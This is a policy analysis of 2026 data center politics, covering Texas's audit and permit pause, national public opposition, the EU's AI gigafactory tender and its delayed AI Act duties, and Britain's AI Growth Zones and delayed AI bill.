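On August 3 Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the grid, and said none could move forward until the audit was finished. Developers had to disclose their public subsidies, power use, water use, efforts to protect neighbors, and ownership, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the new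 requests.

Regulators suspected that many of these projects were speculative but had little information about them. The Texas Tribune reported that the state had asked 377 companies about their water and power use, and 28 had answered.

President Trump, who had launched Stargate at the White House, called Texas's stance "a mistake" in an interview released four days after the order. He said other communities wanted the money that data centers bring (Goldenstein, 2026, *Trump calls Texas’ data center opposition a “mistake”*). Abbott's office defended the pause. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon had more to gain from getting through the audit than from fighting it. By August 11, all four had pledged to address concerns about their energy and water use (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation*).

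The August order left a large gap, because a data center with its own power plant doesn't need the grid. Abbott closed that gap on September 21 by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits for data center projects until the audits were complete. The commission issues the air permits that gas plants need and the stormwater permits that builders need before they clear land. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described the September order as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the election.

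### How much stopped

The pause did not affect data centers already in operation, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. ERCOT delayed its study of the first 300 or so projects in the queue by about four months, to mid-December. But an ERCOT executive said the grid operator had already planned a similar check for the following months and had simply moved it up, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

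The pause on air permits was more complete. Cleanview, a research firm that checks the state's permit database daily, saw no new permits for data center gas plants for almost two months (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*).

Texas kept issuing construction permits after Abbott's order. On October 19, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance reported 35 permitting actions since the order, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. Public Citizen's evidence included at least six new stormwater permits. TCEQ replied that it was complying with the order, and said the next day that it had suspended those permits, according to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*.

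The cause was an online portal that approved applications automatically. Officials had left it running for a month after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits*. They then shut it down, required paper applications and suspended 17 approvals. Kelly Keel, the agency's director, to whom Abbott had addressed the order, left to run the Texas Association of Business from October 2. Public Citizen's *TCEQ’s Revolving Door* criticized the move because the association supports data center expansion.

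Some investors did hesitate. Chevron's final investment decision on a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant in West Texas, planned for a Microsoft data center, could slip from the end of 2026 into 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision*). Chevron still expected to produce power by 2028, and early earthworks continued. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised lenders and developers to check their contract terms on changes in the law and termination. Even a short pause can therefore raise the question of who pays for it, though the parties here were mostly private.

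Other developers kept building without all the permits they needed. In Shackelford County, Vantage was putting up all ten buildings of OpenAI's campus at once, with an air permit for less than half of the power they would use. South of Dallas, Nexus was building a campus for Anthropic that would need 1,600 megawatts from its own gas plant, but it had a permit for about 490. Google had guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments, which helped Nexus obtain a $15 billion loan. Thomas found from satellite images that SpaceX began installing gas turbines near Brownsville before it had any air permit for them.

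These companies were betting that Texas would eventually approve their projects. Building early also improves the odds of approval, because refusing power to ten finished buildings would strand billions of dollars, which makes it harder for an official than refusing a permit for an empty field. The pause did not stop exit costs from growing in this way at sites that already had some of their permits.

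### The restart

On November 5, two days after the election, ERCOT said that 433 of the 465 projects it had questioned had replied. On November 13, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and permitting resumed within three days. Hinojosa's campaign had called the pause a "scam" and predicted that Abbott would lift it on November 4, nine days before his office notified the agency.

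Abbott's September order required the audits to be complete before permits resumed. ERCOT does not plan to publish its findings until December 10, and the utility regulators are to discuss them a week later. Officials had replies from 93 percent of projects, which gave them much more information than they had in August. But Abbott had told the environmental agency to consider that information in its decisions, and Public Citizen complained that the agency was issuing permits without sharing ERCOT's results. The most likely main reason for the pause was the election.

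Within days, the agency approved 2.9 gigawatts of gas plants for data centers, including 35 turbines for SpaceX. Thomas reported that approvals had reached about 5 gigawatts by November 20, and that Texas data centers then had permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power. The permitted total had therefore grown by almost a quarter in a week. For comparison, all the gas plants now operating in Texas have a combined capacity of about 84 gigawatts.

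Many of the permitted plants may never be built. Only about 3 gigawatts were operating or under construction in mid-November, and the rest were waiting for a developer or a customer. A permit is still valuable to a company that expects a less friendly governor. Thomas estimated that Texas could approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts before Hinojosa takes office on January 19, with the upper figure depending on a December 16 vote on Chevron's plant.

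### What Hinojosa has promised

Hinojosa has called for a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections, and for a special session to repeal the tax exemption. She burned a copy of the tax law in a campaign video. Since winning, she has said that she does not hate data centers, only how they take advantage of Texas. She has also said that she looks forward to working with Elon Musk if it benefits Texans.

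The legislature meets from January 12, but bills passed in the spring generally take effect only on September 1, 2027. A moratorium that started on her first day, January 19, would have to last more than seven months to hold until then. She can replace Abbott's orders and choose who chairs the utility and environmental commissions, but she told Fox News that she has no power to stop data centers that already have their permits. Each approval before she takes office therefore leaves fewer projects that her moratorium could stop. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought the rush could hurt developers by making Democrats push her harder to take a firm stand.

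The tax exemption may be easier to end. Mesa reports that 23 senators, about three-quarters of the Texas Senate, support repeal, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. A senior House member said in August that he expected to pass a full repeal, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Texas could then end its exemption, whereas Virginia's legislature failed to end its own in the same year. It will be harder to decide whether to take the exemption away from companies that already have it, because the law offered it to them for 20 years.

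### Did host communities defend the data centers?

Most places in Texas due to host data centers wanted to keep them out, although host communities would be expected to defend them if local taxes and jobs made restraint harder. A June poll by the University of Texas and the Texas Politics Project found that 56 percent of Texans opposed data centers in their communities. Opposition was higher among rural Texans, at 62 percent, and most planned data centers are in rural areas outside any city. "I have never voted for a Democrat. I'm about to," a cattle rancher told a legislative hearing about data centers and the power lines that would serve them.

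Local officials often tried to stop projects and found that they lacked the authority. Hood County twice rejected a moratorium in February after a state senator warned that it would be illegal. Hill County adopted the state's first moratorium in May, then withdrew it a month later when a developer sued for $100 million. Angelina County's top official told residents that state legislators had limited counties' powers "on purpose," according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city with a moratorium. The Hill County lawsuit shows that a government that never subsidized a data center can still face a large claim for trying to restrain one.

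But nearly all of these fights were over data centers that had not yet been built. Nobody proposed closing the Abilene campus, so it is unclear whether Abilene would have defended it. Loudoun County, Virginia, which relies heavily on data center taxes, would probably have reacted very differently from Hill County. Communities may defend a data center only once its taxes are part of their budgets.

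### The national backlash

Opposition to data centers grew quickly across the country. Heatmap Pro, part of the climate news company Heatmap, has asked registered voters the same question four times, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

| Poll date | Share who would oppose a data center near their home |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 42 percent |
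| February 2026 | 51 percent |
| May 2026 | About 70 percent |
| August 2026 | About 75 percent |

Other polls find somewhat lower opposition, partly because they offer different answer choices. A late-August poll for The Economist, described in YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026), also asked about the country as a whole. Fifty-one percent said building new data centers was bad for the country and 20 percent said it was good, so the opposition goes beyond not wanting one nearby.

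In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on the largest new data centers, and lawmakers in more than a dozen other states considered similar limits. Researchers at Caltech have counted at least 88 canceled projects since 2021. On November 3 voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, favoring restrictions or opposing development in 40 of them. Keisha Lance Bottoms won the Georgia governor's race after campaigning for a statewide pause.

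The issue's effect on the elections for Congress, where Democrats won both houses, is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), concluded that AI probably changed few results apart from ballot measures and some local races. Both can be true, since voters can care about an issue without it changing which party they choose. In Texas, Abbott lost despite having adopted much of his opponent's position, but the race involved too many other issues to attribute his defeat to data centers alone.

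### Water and bills, or dangerous AI?

Most of this opposition has little to do with the risks of AI models. Abbott's audit covered water, power, noise and ownership but not the models a data center would train, and Hinojosa's proposals do not mention them either. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half cited the drain on resources, including 18 percent who named water, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

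The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* provides the best evidence that the two concerns are separate. Between its March survey and the next one, opposition to a local data center rose 12 points, to 61 percent, while people's expectations of AI and views on regulating it hardly changed. Growing fear of AI therefore cannot explain the increase. But people already had negative views of AI's effects on privacy, children and jobs, which may have made them more likely to object to a data center nearby.

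An August survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually favors the technology industry, found signs of this. According to *Data centers are Americans’ least favored form of development*, a majority supported building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but support fell when the purpose was training AI models. A data center for banking needs water and power too, so some people must object to AI itself. Support was also lower for an AI laboratory's offices, which would hardly strain the grid. The survey does not show whether these people fear losing their jobs or control of advanced AI, and only the second fear is a natural reason to support a training cap.

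Politicians can still combine opposition to data centers with other concerns about AI. In August, Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican candidate for the US Senate, proposed a plan that would ban rural data centers and make companies criminally liable if their chatbots endanger children. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes candidates of both parties who campaigned on electricity bills, job losses and children's use of chatbots together, and expects AI to lead the new Congress's agenda. According to Transformer, strong AI laws had become much more likely, though they would still need Trump's signature. Anger about data centers may therefore give legislators a reason to take up AI, without settling what they should do about dangerous models.

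### Could companies buy off the opposition?

Two days after the midterms, OpenAI made new promises to the communities that host its data centers (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Several of them closely match what Hinojosa wants to put into law.

| Hinojosa's demand | OpenAI's pledge |
|---|---|
| No nondisclosure agreements | None, apart from narrow protection for security and trade secrets |
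| Proof that households won't pay more for power or water | Full payment for electricity and grid upgrades |
| Licensed union labor | Job forecasts to help unions and training providers prepare |
| A community voice in where data centers go | Published plans and noise projections, and a local contact |
| An end to subsidies | No matching pledge |

OpenAI also promised to use less power when the grid is strained, and asked lawmakers to make some of its commitments mandatory for the whole industry. Its pledges to communities focused more on giving them information than on letting them block projects. None of the pledges concerns which models it trains.

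Companies can easily afford to offer more. A $100 million payment to a county would add about 0.3 percent to the estimated cost of OpenAI's Milam campus in Texas. If money and quieter cooling equipment satisfied most opponents, the movement could end with data centers that disturb their neighbors less but no limit on AI. A developer can also move to a community that wants the tax revenue, as Trump suggested, but moving would not make the model it trains any safer.

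So far, though, the companies' promises have not reduced public opposition. OpenAI first pledged to cover its electricity costs in January 2026, Anthropic made a similar pledge in February, and seven companies signed one at the White House in March. Opposition in the Heatmap polls rose from 51 to 75 percent between February and August. Many people may not have heard of the pledges or may not believe them. Some would oppose a data center on any terms, even if it lowered their bills.

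OpenAI has also promised to provide "financial assurances" to protect other electricity customers if a project is delayed or canceled. The promise as described doesn't cover a campus that closes after opening. If it did, a government could later limit AI with less fear of leaving households to pay for unused power lines.

Local opposition could also help restraint by giving regulators more knowledge and power. Inspectors cannot enforce a training cap without knowing where the large campuses are and who owns them. In August, neither Texas nor the federal government had a database of data centers, but ERCOT has since collected ownership and power details from more than 400 proposed projects. Texas regulators also admitted in August that they had no explicit authority over effects on communities and would rely on developers' own statements, according to Holland & Knight. They are expected to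 ask the legislature for wider powers over data centers in 2027. If they get them, a Texas agency will be able to demand answers from the operators of the country's largest AI campuses, although so far it has only sought information about electricity and water.

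## The European Union: AI gigafactories and the softening of AI rules

The European Union plans to support data centers as a customer, whereas Texas and Virginia support them partly by giving up tax revenue. The EU has offered to buy computing time at up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centers for training and running advanced models, before anyone has built the centers.

While preparing this offer, the EU postponed parts of its AI Act and dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The softer rules probably came from the same worry as the investment in computing, that Europe's economy was falling behind, rather than from the investment itself.

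### How much money is there?

In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced InvestAI, a program to "mobilize" €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The total combines public money with the private money it might attract. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it through an industry initiative.

In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) gave the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, the legal basis to support gigafactories too. EuroHPC JU invited bids on July 30. By then the plan had grown from four sites to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for private investment of at least €20 billion, according to *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing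 capacity* (EUbusiness, 2026).

| Sum | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | All of InvestAI | Announced target, mostly private money |
| €20 billion | Gigafactories within InvestAI | Announced target |
| At least €20 billion | Private investment in the seven sites | Hoped for |
| Up to €4 billion | EU purchases when the sites expand | Depends on the next long-term EU budget |
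| Up to €1 billion | EU purchases in the first phase | Committed |

Member states must at least match the EU's purchases in both phases. The committed €1 billion is half a percent of the InvestAI headline.

The gigafactory sites are small by American standards. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require four medium-sized sites to reach at least 120 megawatts each and three large ones at least 150. These minimums total 930 megawatts, less than the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle has alone. Consortia may build beyond the minimums, but the EU will not increase its funding if they do.

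Quartz (2026) reports that an early call for ideas drew 76 responses. One bid comes from Nokia, the Nordic telecoms company Telia and three smaller firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

Governments have been slower. Bids for the large sites were due on December 3, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to February 4, 2027, to give states time to finish their budgets and commit money.

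### How the promise to buy works

The regulation allowed the EU either to pay part of the construction cost or to guarantee purchases of the same value. The tender uses purchases, which work like this:

1. Each participating state says how much it will spend on computing time at a site on its territory. Eighteen states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.
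2. Groups of companies bid, offering a price per chip for each hour of use. The winners sign a framework contract lasting up to six and a half years and, with it, a first order for computing time.
3. Each group borrows against that order, raises the rest of the money and builds the first phase within 18 months.
4. Once the site passes a technical audit, the EU and the states start paying, and they continue for five years.
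5. If the next EU budget provides the money, the public buyers place further orders and the operator has a year to expand the site.

The EU's purchases may not exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure (chips, storage, networking and similar equipment). The operator must pay for the building, the electricity and the staff. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion in investment.

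For a gigafactory with €3 billion of computing infrastructure, a 17 percent EU contribution would be €510 million. An equal contribution from member states would bring public purchases to €1.02 billion, or 34 percent. But each site also has a fixed ceiling, and only the first phase is a firm commitment.

| | Medium-sized site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| 17 percent of €3 billion | €510 million | €510 million |
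| Ceiling on EU purchases | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Most the EU could spend | €500 million | €510 million |
| Most the EU and states could spend, if states match it exactly | €1 billion | €1.02 billion |
| Firm first-phase purchases, EU and states | €200 million | €400 million |
| Firm purchases per year | €40 million | €80 million |

The committed purchases at the large site equal only 13 percent of the cost of its computing infrastructure. At 8 percent interest, five yearly payments of €80 million would repay a loan of about €320 million. In practice the operator could borrow less than that, because it also has to pay to run the site. Lenders would have to rely mostly on revenue from private customers for repayment.

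### What a government would owe after a restriction

Governments can still back out at little cost. According to earlier guidance from EuroHPC JU, a state must pay if a site on its territory wins, and otherwise its commitment lapses. The EU can also decline to fund the expansion, because the contracts commit it to funding only the first phase.

Suppose instead that European governments order a large gigafactory to close after two years of operation. The public buyers would have €240 million left to pay under the purchase contract, half of it EU money. Under the preliminary terms in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), the operator bills these buyers each quarter for services it has delivered, so the bills would stop after the site closed. The operator could sue for the lost payments, arguing that its own customers had made delivery impossible, and EU courts would decide the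 case.

The owners might also claim for the lost value of the whole site, which would be a much larger sum. EU courts have generally refused to make the EU compensate companies for losses caused by lawful legislation, so a claim over an EU-wide limit would probably fail. If a member state closed a site on its own, the owners could sue in its national courts, which may protect property owners more strongly.

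A cap on training would hurt the public buyers less than closure would. They are buying a mix of services, and at the large sites 40 percent of the first order is for ready-made AI services, such as access to existing models. A cap would leave most of those services available, so the buyers would still get something for the money they owe.

The EU could afford even the worst case, since its first-phase purchases at all seven sites come to about €200 million a year, roughly 0.1% of its annual budget. Resistance to closing a site would come more from its users, because the regulation gives free computing time to public bodies and to small companies working on new products, and after a few years some of them would have trouble managing without it.

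The EU will also have some control over the sites. Each gigafactory will have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. This body must approve changes of ownership and any significant change in the site's purpose, and it will monitor who uses the site. Its job is to protect European security and independence, and it has no explicit power to stop a training run. But it would know more about a site's customers than Texas officials know about the customers of data centers in their state.

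The US government will also have some control over the gigafactories, because EuroHPC JU's preliminary terms would require operators to comply with American restrictions on how they use American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chip supplies, so most gigafactories will probably depend on chips designed in the United States.

### The American customers

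The EU wants gigafactories to reduce its dependence on American technology companies, but those companies may become the main customers. The tender lets hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google serve as anchor customers, whose early commitments make a project easier to finance. They can run their share of the computing themselves, and the services they sell with it may be exempt from some of the tender's sovereignty rules.

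Open Future, a European think tank, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the companies with enough demand to fill such large sites are likely to be the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also objects that the EU is steering its AI industry toward very large data centers without knowing whether European companies will need them.

According to the tender, big customers can help a gigafactory open on time and make money in its first years. This fits the existing market. Open Future cites a Commission study which found that data center developers often lease new space to the three American companies because those contracts pay back the investment faster. Bidders must still present a plan, with dates, for bringing in more European users, and the screening of users also covers the hyperscalers' own customers.

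The plan could easily fail, because an operator with a reliable tenant has little reason to replace that tenant with hundreds of small ones. If hyperscalers fill the sites, a European limit on training there would directly affect American companies, and the US government would probably object. But hyperscalers have many uses for computing besides training, so they could keep paying for a restricted site that a start-up would have to abandon.

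### Which rules did the EU soften?

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements were due to start in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Separate requirements apply to companies that develop general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Date | Computing | Rules |
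|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | InvestAI announced | Commission plans to withdraw the AI liability directive |
| August 2025 | | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | | Commission proposes delays in the Digital Omnibus |
| January 2026 | Regulation 2026/150 adopted | |
| May 2026 | | Parliament and member states agree on the delays |
| July 2026 | Call for bids opens | |
| August 2026 | | Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
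| 2027 | Construction due to start | First delayed high-risk duties begin in December |

The liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. A separate law on defective products, which covers software, applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It helps people who suffer injury or property damage, but not someone who is denied a job because of a biased program.

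The Digital Omnibus is a package of changes to EU technology laws. Its final version delayed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. It also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

### Did investment cause the softer rules?

Money already committed to gigafactories cannot explain the delays to the AI rules. When the Commission proposed the delays in November 2025, it had no legal basis for supporting gigafactories and had not promised to buy anything. As of early December 2026, nobody has signed a gigafactory contract. The five-step argument, in which a government first backs a buildout and then hesitates to restrict it, therefore does not fit what has happened so far.

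The hope of attracting future investment is a more plausible cause of the softening of AI rules. The Commission needs at least €20 billion from private investors, who will want to see European companies buying AI services. Rules that make AI harder to use in hiring or banking could reduce that demand.

But the delays were probably not meant mainly to protect gigafactories. The Commission left in place the duties on companies that train large models, which are the most likely to need so many chips. The delays mostly help companies that sell or use AI for particular tasks, many of which will never rent time at a gigafactory.

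The evidence better fits a common cause, with concern about competitiveness driving both the investment in computing and the softening of AI rules. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the Commission. It warned that the EU was falling behind the United States and China, and called for more computing capacity and simpler technology rules. A year later he urged the EU to pause the high-risk part of the AI Act. The 2026 regulation cites the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's plan for acting on such advice, as a reason for investing in computing.

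There were also other pressures to delay the rules. The Commission's main stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late. European executives asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration attacked EU technology rules during trade talks. Britain put off its own AI bill around the same time, which suggests a wider change in political mood.

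Investment may still have had a smaller effect. Officials trying to attract billions for data centers probably listened more carefully when companies complained about regulation. But the EU would probably have delayed the high-risk rules even without a gigafactory program.

### The duties that remain

Developers of general-purpose models must still document how their models work, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A gigafactory with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform that many in about three days, so any serious training run at a large gigafactory would cross the threshold.

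The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

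These powers mainly limit release. The Act gives the Commission no clear authority to stop a training run, so a training cap would need a new law.

Once the sites open, probably in 2028 or later, the Commission will be enforcing these duties while helping to pay for the places where some of the models are trained. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called European AI "essential for our future independence", so acting against a leading European model could embarrass the Commission. But the duties were in force before any consortium signed a contract, so a gigafactory's owners could not say that the AI Act broke a promise they had relied on, as Virginia's data center companies could say of repeal. The owners could make that argument against a training cap adopted after they had built.

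## The United Kingdom: AI Growth Zones and the delayed AI bill

Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. It had named five AI Growth Zones, where data centers get help with electricity and planning, and aimed to roughly triple the country's data center capacity by 2030. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister during 2026 and kept the zones and the capacity goal.

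### What a developer gets in a zone

The most valuable benefit is probably a quick connection to the grid. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported in July 2026 that the queue of customers waiting to draw power had grown from 41 to 125 gigawatts in seven months (cited in Anthony, GridteamAI, *Pipe dream*, 2026). Data centers accounted for about 73 gigawatts, 1.6 times Great Britain's peak demand the previous winter.

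The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) explains how zones can move ahead in this queue. The grid operator can reserve capacity for a zone or give it capacity freed when another project drops out. The department expects the whole package to bring power up to five years sooner.

Some zones are also due to get cheaper electricity from April 2027. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the lines can carry south, and the grid operator then pays some of them to stop. A data center nearby could use that power and reduce those payments. The government plans to pass the savings on to data centers through discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East of England. It says other customers will pay nothing extra.

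The government estimates that the discount could save a 500-megawatt data center up to £80 million a year. At the Scottish rate, a site of that size running at full power all year would save £105 million, so the government is assuming that it uses about three-quarters of its capacity. The discount creates little lock-in, because the government will review it in 2030 and a data center that closed would stop receiving it.

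English councils may keep all growth in business rates, a property tax on companies, in an AI Growth Zone for 25 years. The department expects this to bring in £5 million to £10 million per site each year. That is far less than Loudoun County, Virginia, collects, but a council that had budgeted for the money would still have reason to object to restraint.

Public money is more directly at risk in Lanarkshire, Scotland. In August 2026 the National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, provided a £202 million guarantee as part of a £300 million financing package for the developer DataVita, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). OpenAI requested this kind of protection from the US government and then disowned the request. A limit on AI that ruined DataVita's customers could cost the British government money, though not enough to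 decide national policy.

### Five zones and a 6-gigawatt goal

| Zone | Location | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Culham | Oxfordshire, England | January 2025 |
| North East | Blyth and Cobalt Park, England | September 2025 |
| North Wales | Anglesey and Gwynedd | November 2025 |
| South Wales | Bridgend to Newport | November 2025 |
| Lanarkshire | Scotland | January 2026 |

DataVita is expanding one data center in Lanarkshire and building a second. In South Wales, the cloud company Nebius has agreed to install AI equipment at a campus in Newport, the first such commitment announced in that zone, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. The article also reports little sign so far that zone status speeds up planning. One of the two councils hosting the North East zone granted ten relevant permissions in 2025, up from four in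 2024, but many of those projects were already in the planning system.

*Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), reports that the United Kingdom has about 2 gigawatts of data center capacity and that the government estimates it will need around 6 by 2030. The gap is probably larger than 4 gigawatts, because the 2 gigawatts cover all data centers, while HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) gives the 6 gigawatts as AI capacity alone. Each AI Growth Zone is meant to support more than 500 megawatts, so five zones of the minimum size would add only 2.5 gigawatts. Electricity prices are another obstacle. Clark and colleagues cite a think tank's finding that powering a data center costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

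Even the full 6 gigawatts would be less than the 10 planned for OpenAI's campus in Ohio.

### Moving decisions from councils to ministers

Local councils normally decide whether a developer may build. In England, they must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centers. Ministers can also "call in" an application, which means they decide it instead of the council, and the government plans to have councils refer relevant AI projects to ministers.

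Developers can avoid the council by asking to use the planning system for nationally significant infrastructure, where a minister decides. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) will guide those decisions, and the public can comment on it until January 8, 2027. The government has explored cutting the time for these decisions from 18 months to 12. Scotland and Wales, which have three of the five zones, run their own planning systems.

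Central approval could make later restraint harder, because a minister who has overruled a council will be embarrassed to admit the campus was a mistake. British planning law also generally entitles owners to compensation when an authority revokes a permission, but a cap on training would leave the permission in place, so it should not lead to such a claim.

### Whom ministers met, and where their numbers came from

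*Zoned Out*, published in October 2026 by the British campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, examines how the government developed the zones. The group counted the meetings that ministers and the most senior officials held on data centers between July 2024 and June 2026. It used freedom of information requests to obtain minutes and the basis for official figures.

*Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell 2026), whose author advised on the study, reports that businesses made up 79.3 percent of the organizations in the ministerial meetings. Ministers met 137 businesses and two community groups, and they met both groups only after deciding to make their areas zones. No environmental group met a minister or senior official. In the three months before the government published its package for the zones, all 30 organizations that ministers met about AI infrastructure were businesses.

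Ministers planning data centers would be expected to meet the companies that build them, and readers cannot tell from a count of meetings whether a company changed anyone's mind. The count also leaves out meetings held by advisers such as Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan that first recommended the zones. Spotlight on Corruption is itself campaigning for a pause on new zones.

The study's findings about official figures are harder to dismiss. In September 2025 the government said the North East zone was set to attract up to £20 billion. When asked for the basis of this figure, officials said it was an estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. No company had committed that sum. Ten large data centers in the region had already received planning permission six months before the government created the zone.

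The government also promised 5,000 jobs in the North East. It acknowledged to Foxglove, a legal campaign group, that its job estimates came from the data centers' developer. Officials reused the North East number for South Wales and scaled it down to 3,400 for Lanarkshire.

The £10 billion campus at Blyth, in the North East zone, should directly create 400 permanent jobs on site, according to Clark and colleagues, or one for every £25 million invested. The figure of 5,000 jobs covers the whole zone and includes construction work, so the two are not directly comparable. But a minister who wanted to close the campus would probably be challenged over the larger figure.

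### The Data Centre Covenant

The government published its Data Centre Covenant on October 28, 2026, the day after *Zoned Out*, as local opposition was growing. The Covenant consists of five voluntary tests for developers:

- pay for any energy costs they create
- invest in the local community
- limit water and energy use, and reuse waste heat where practical
- create local jobs and apprenticeships, and favor British suppliers
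- provide secure computing for the health service and other public bodies, and share relevant information with the government

According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a developer that fails the covenant's five tests faces no stated penalty, but a "strategic" project must pass them to qualify for extra help. The government can reserve grid connections for strategic projects and help them take over connection contracts from other data centers. "Exceptionally strategic" projects may generate their own power temporarily, for example with gas turbines. The government has not yet defined "strategic".

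Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the Covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026). A government spokesperson replied that data centers were vital to the economy and that ministers expected them to use clean power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances".

None of the tests concerns the models that a data center trains. The government could still add one that does while it decides what "strategic" means, for example by requiring developers to let officials evaluate their models. President Biden's order on federal land contained a similar condition. Companies would have more reason to accept the condition before they get grid connections than after.

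Ministers show no sign of wanting to slow data center construction. In early November, the growth minister said building would continue because data centers were "essential infrastructure" (Chen 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). Days later the chancellor, John Healey, said "we have to develop more data centres", but he wanted to avoid an American-style "free-for-all" and made his support conditional on benefits for communities (Jarvis 2026, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*).

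### A supercomputer canceled and revived

In August 2024, within a month of taking office, the same Labour government had canceled a supercomputer costing about £800 million. The previous Conservative government had chosen Edinburgh as the site in October 2023, and the University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building to house the machine. Labour also dropped £500 million for other AI computing, saying the Conservatives had never set aside the money.

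Direct funding can therefore be easy to withdraw. The computer did not exist yet, so no users depended on it, and most of the money was unspent. The withdrawal mainly hurt the university and researchers who had hoped to use the machine.

Scientists and technology companies criticized the cancellation, and ten months later, in June 2025, the government promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers had canceled the first one to save money, not because of any danger from AI, so the episode is weak evidence of whether they would give up a computer for safety reasons.

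### How the AI bill slipped

In July 2024 the government used the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, to promise to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. In January 2025 it accepted Clifford's plan for AI growth, including the zones. The following month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks instead of bias. By June, ministers had delayed the bill for at least another year, saying they wanted a broader law that also dealt with copyright.

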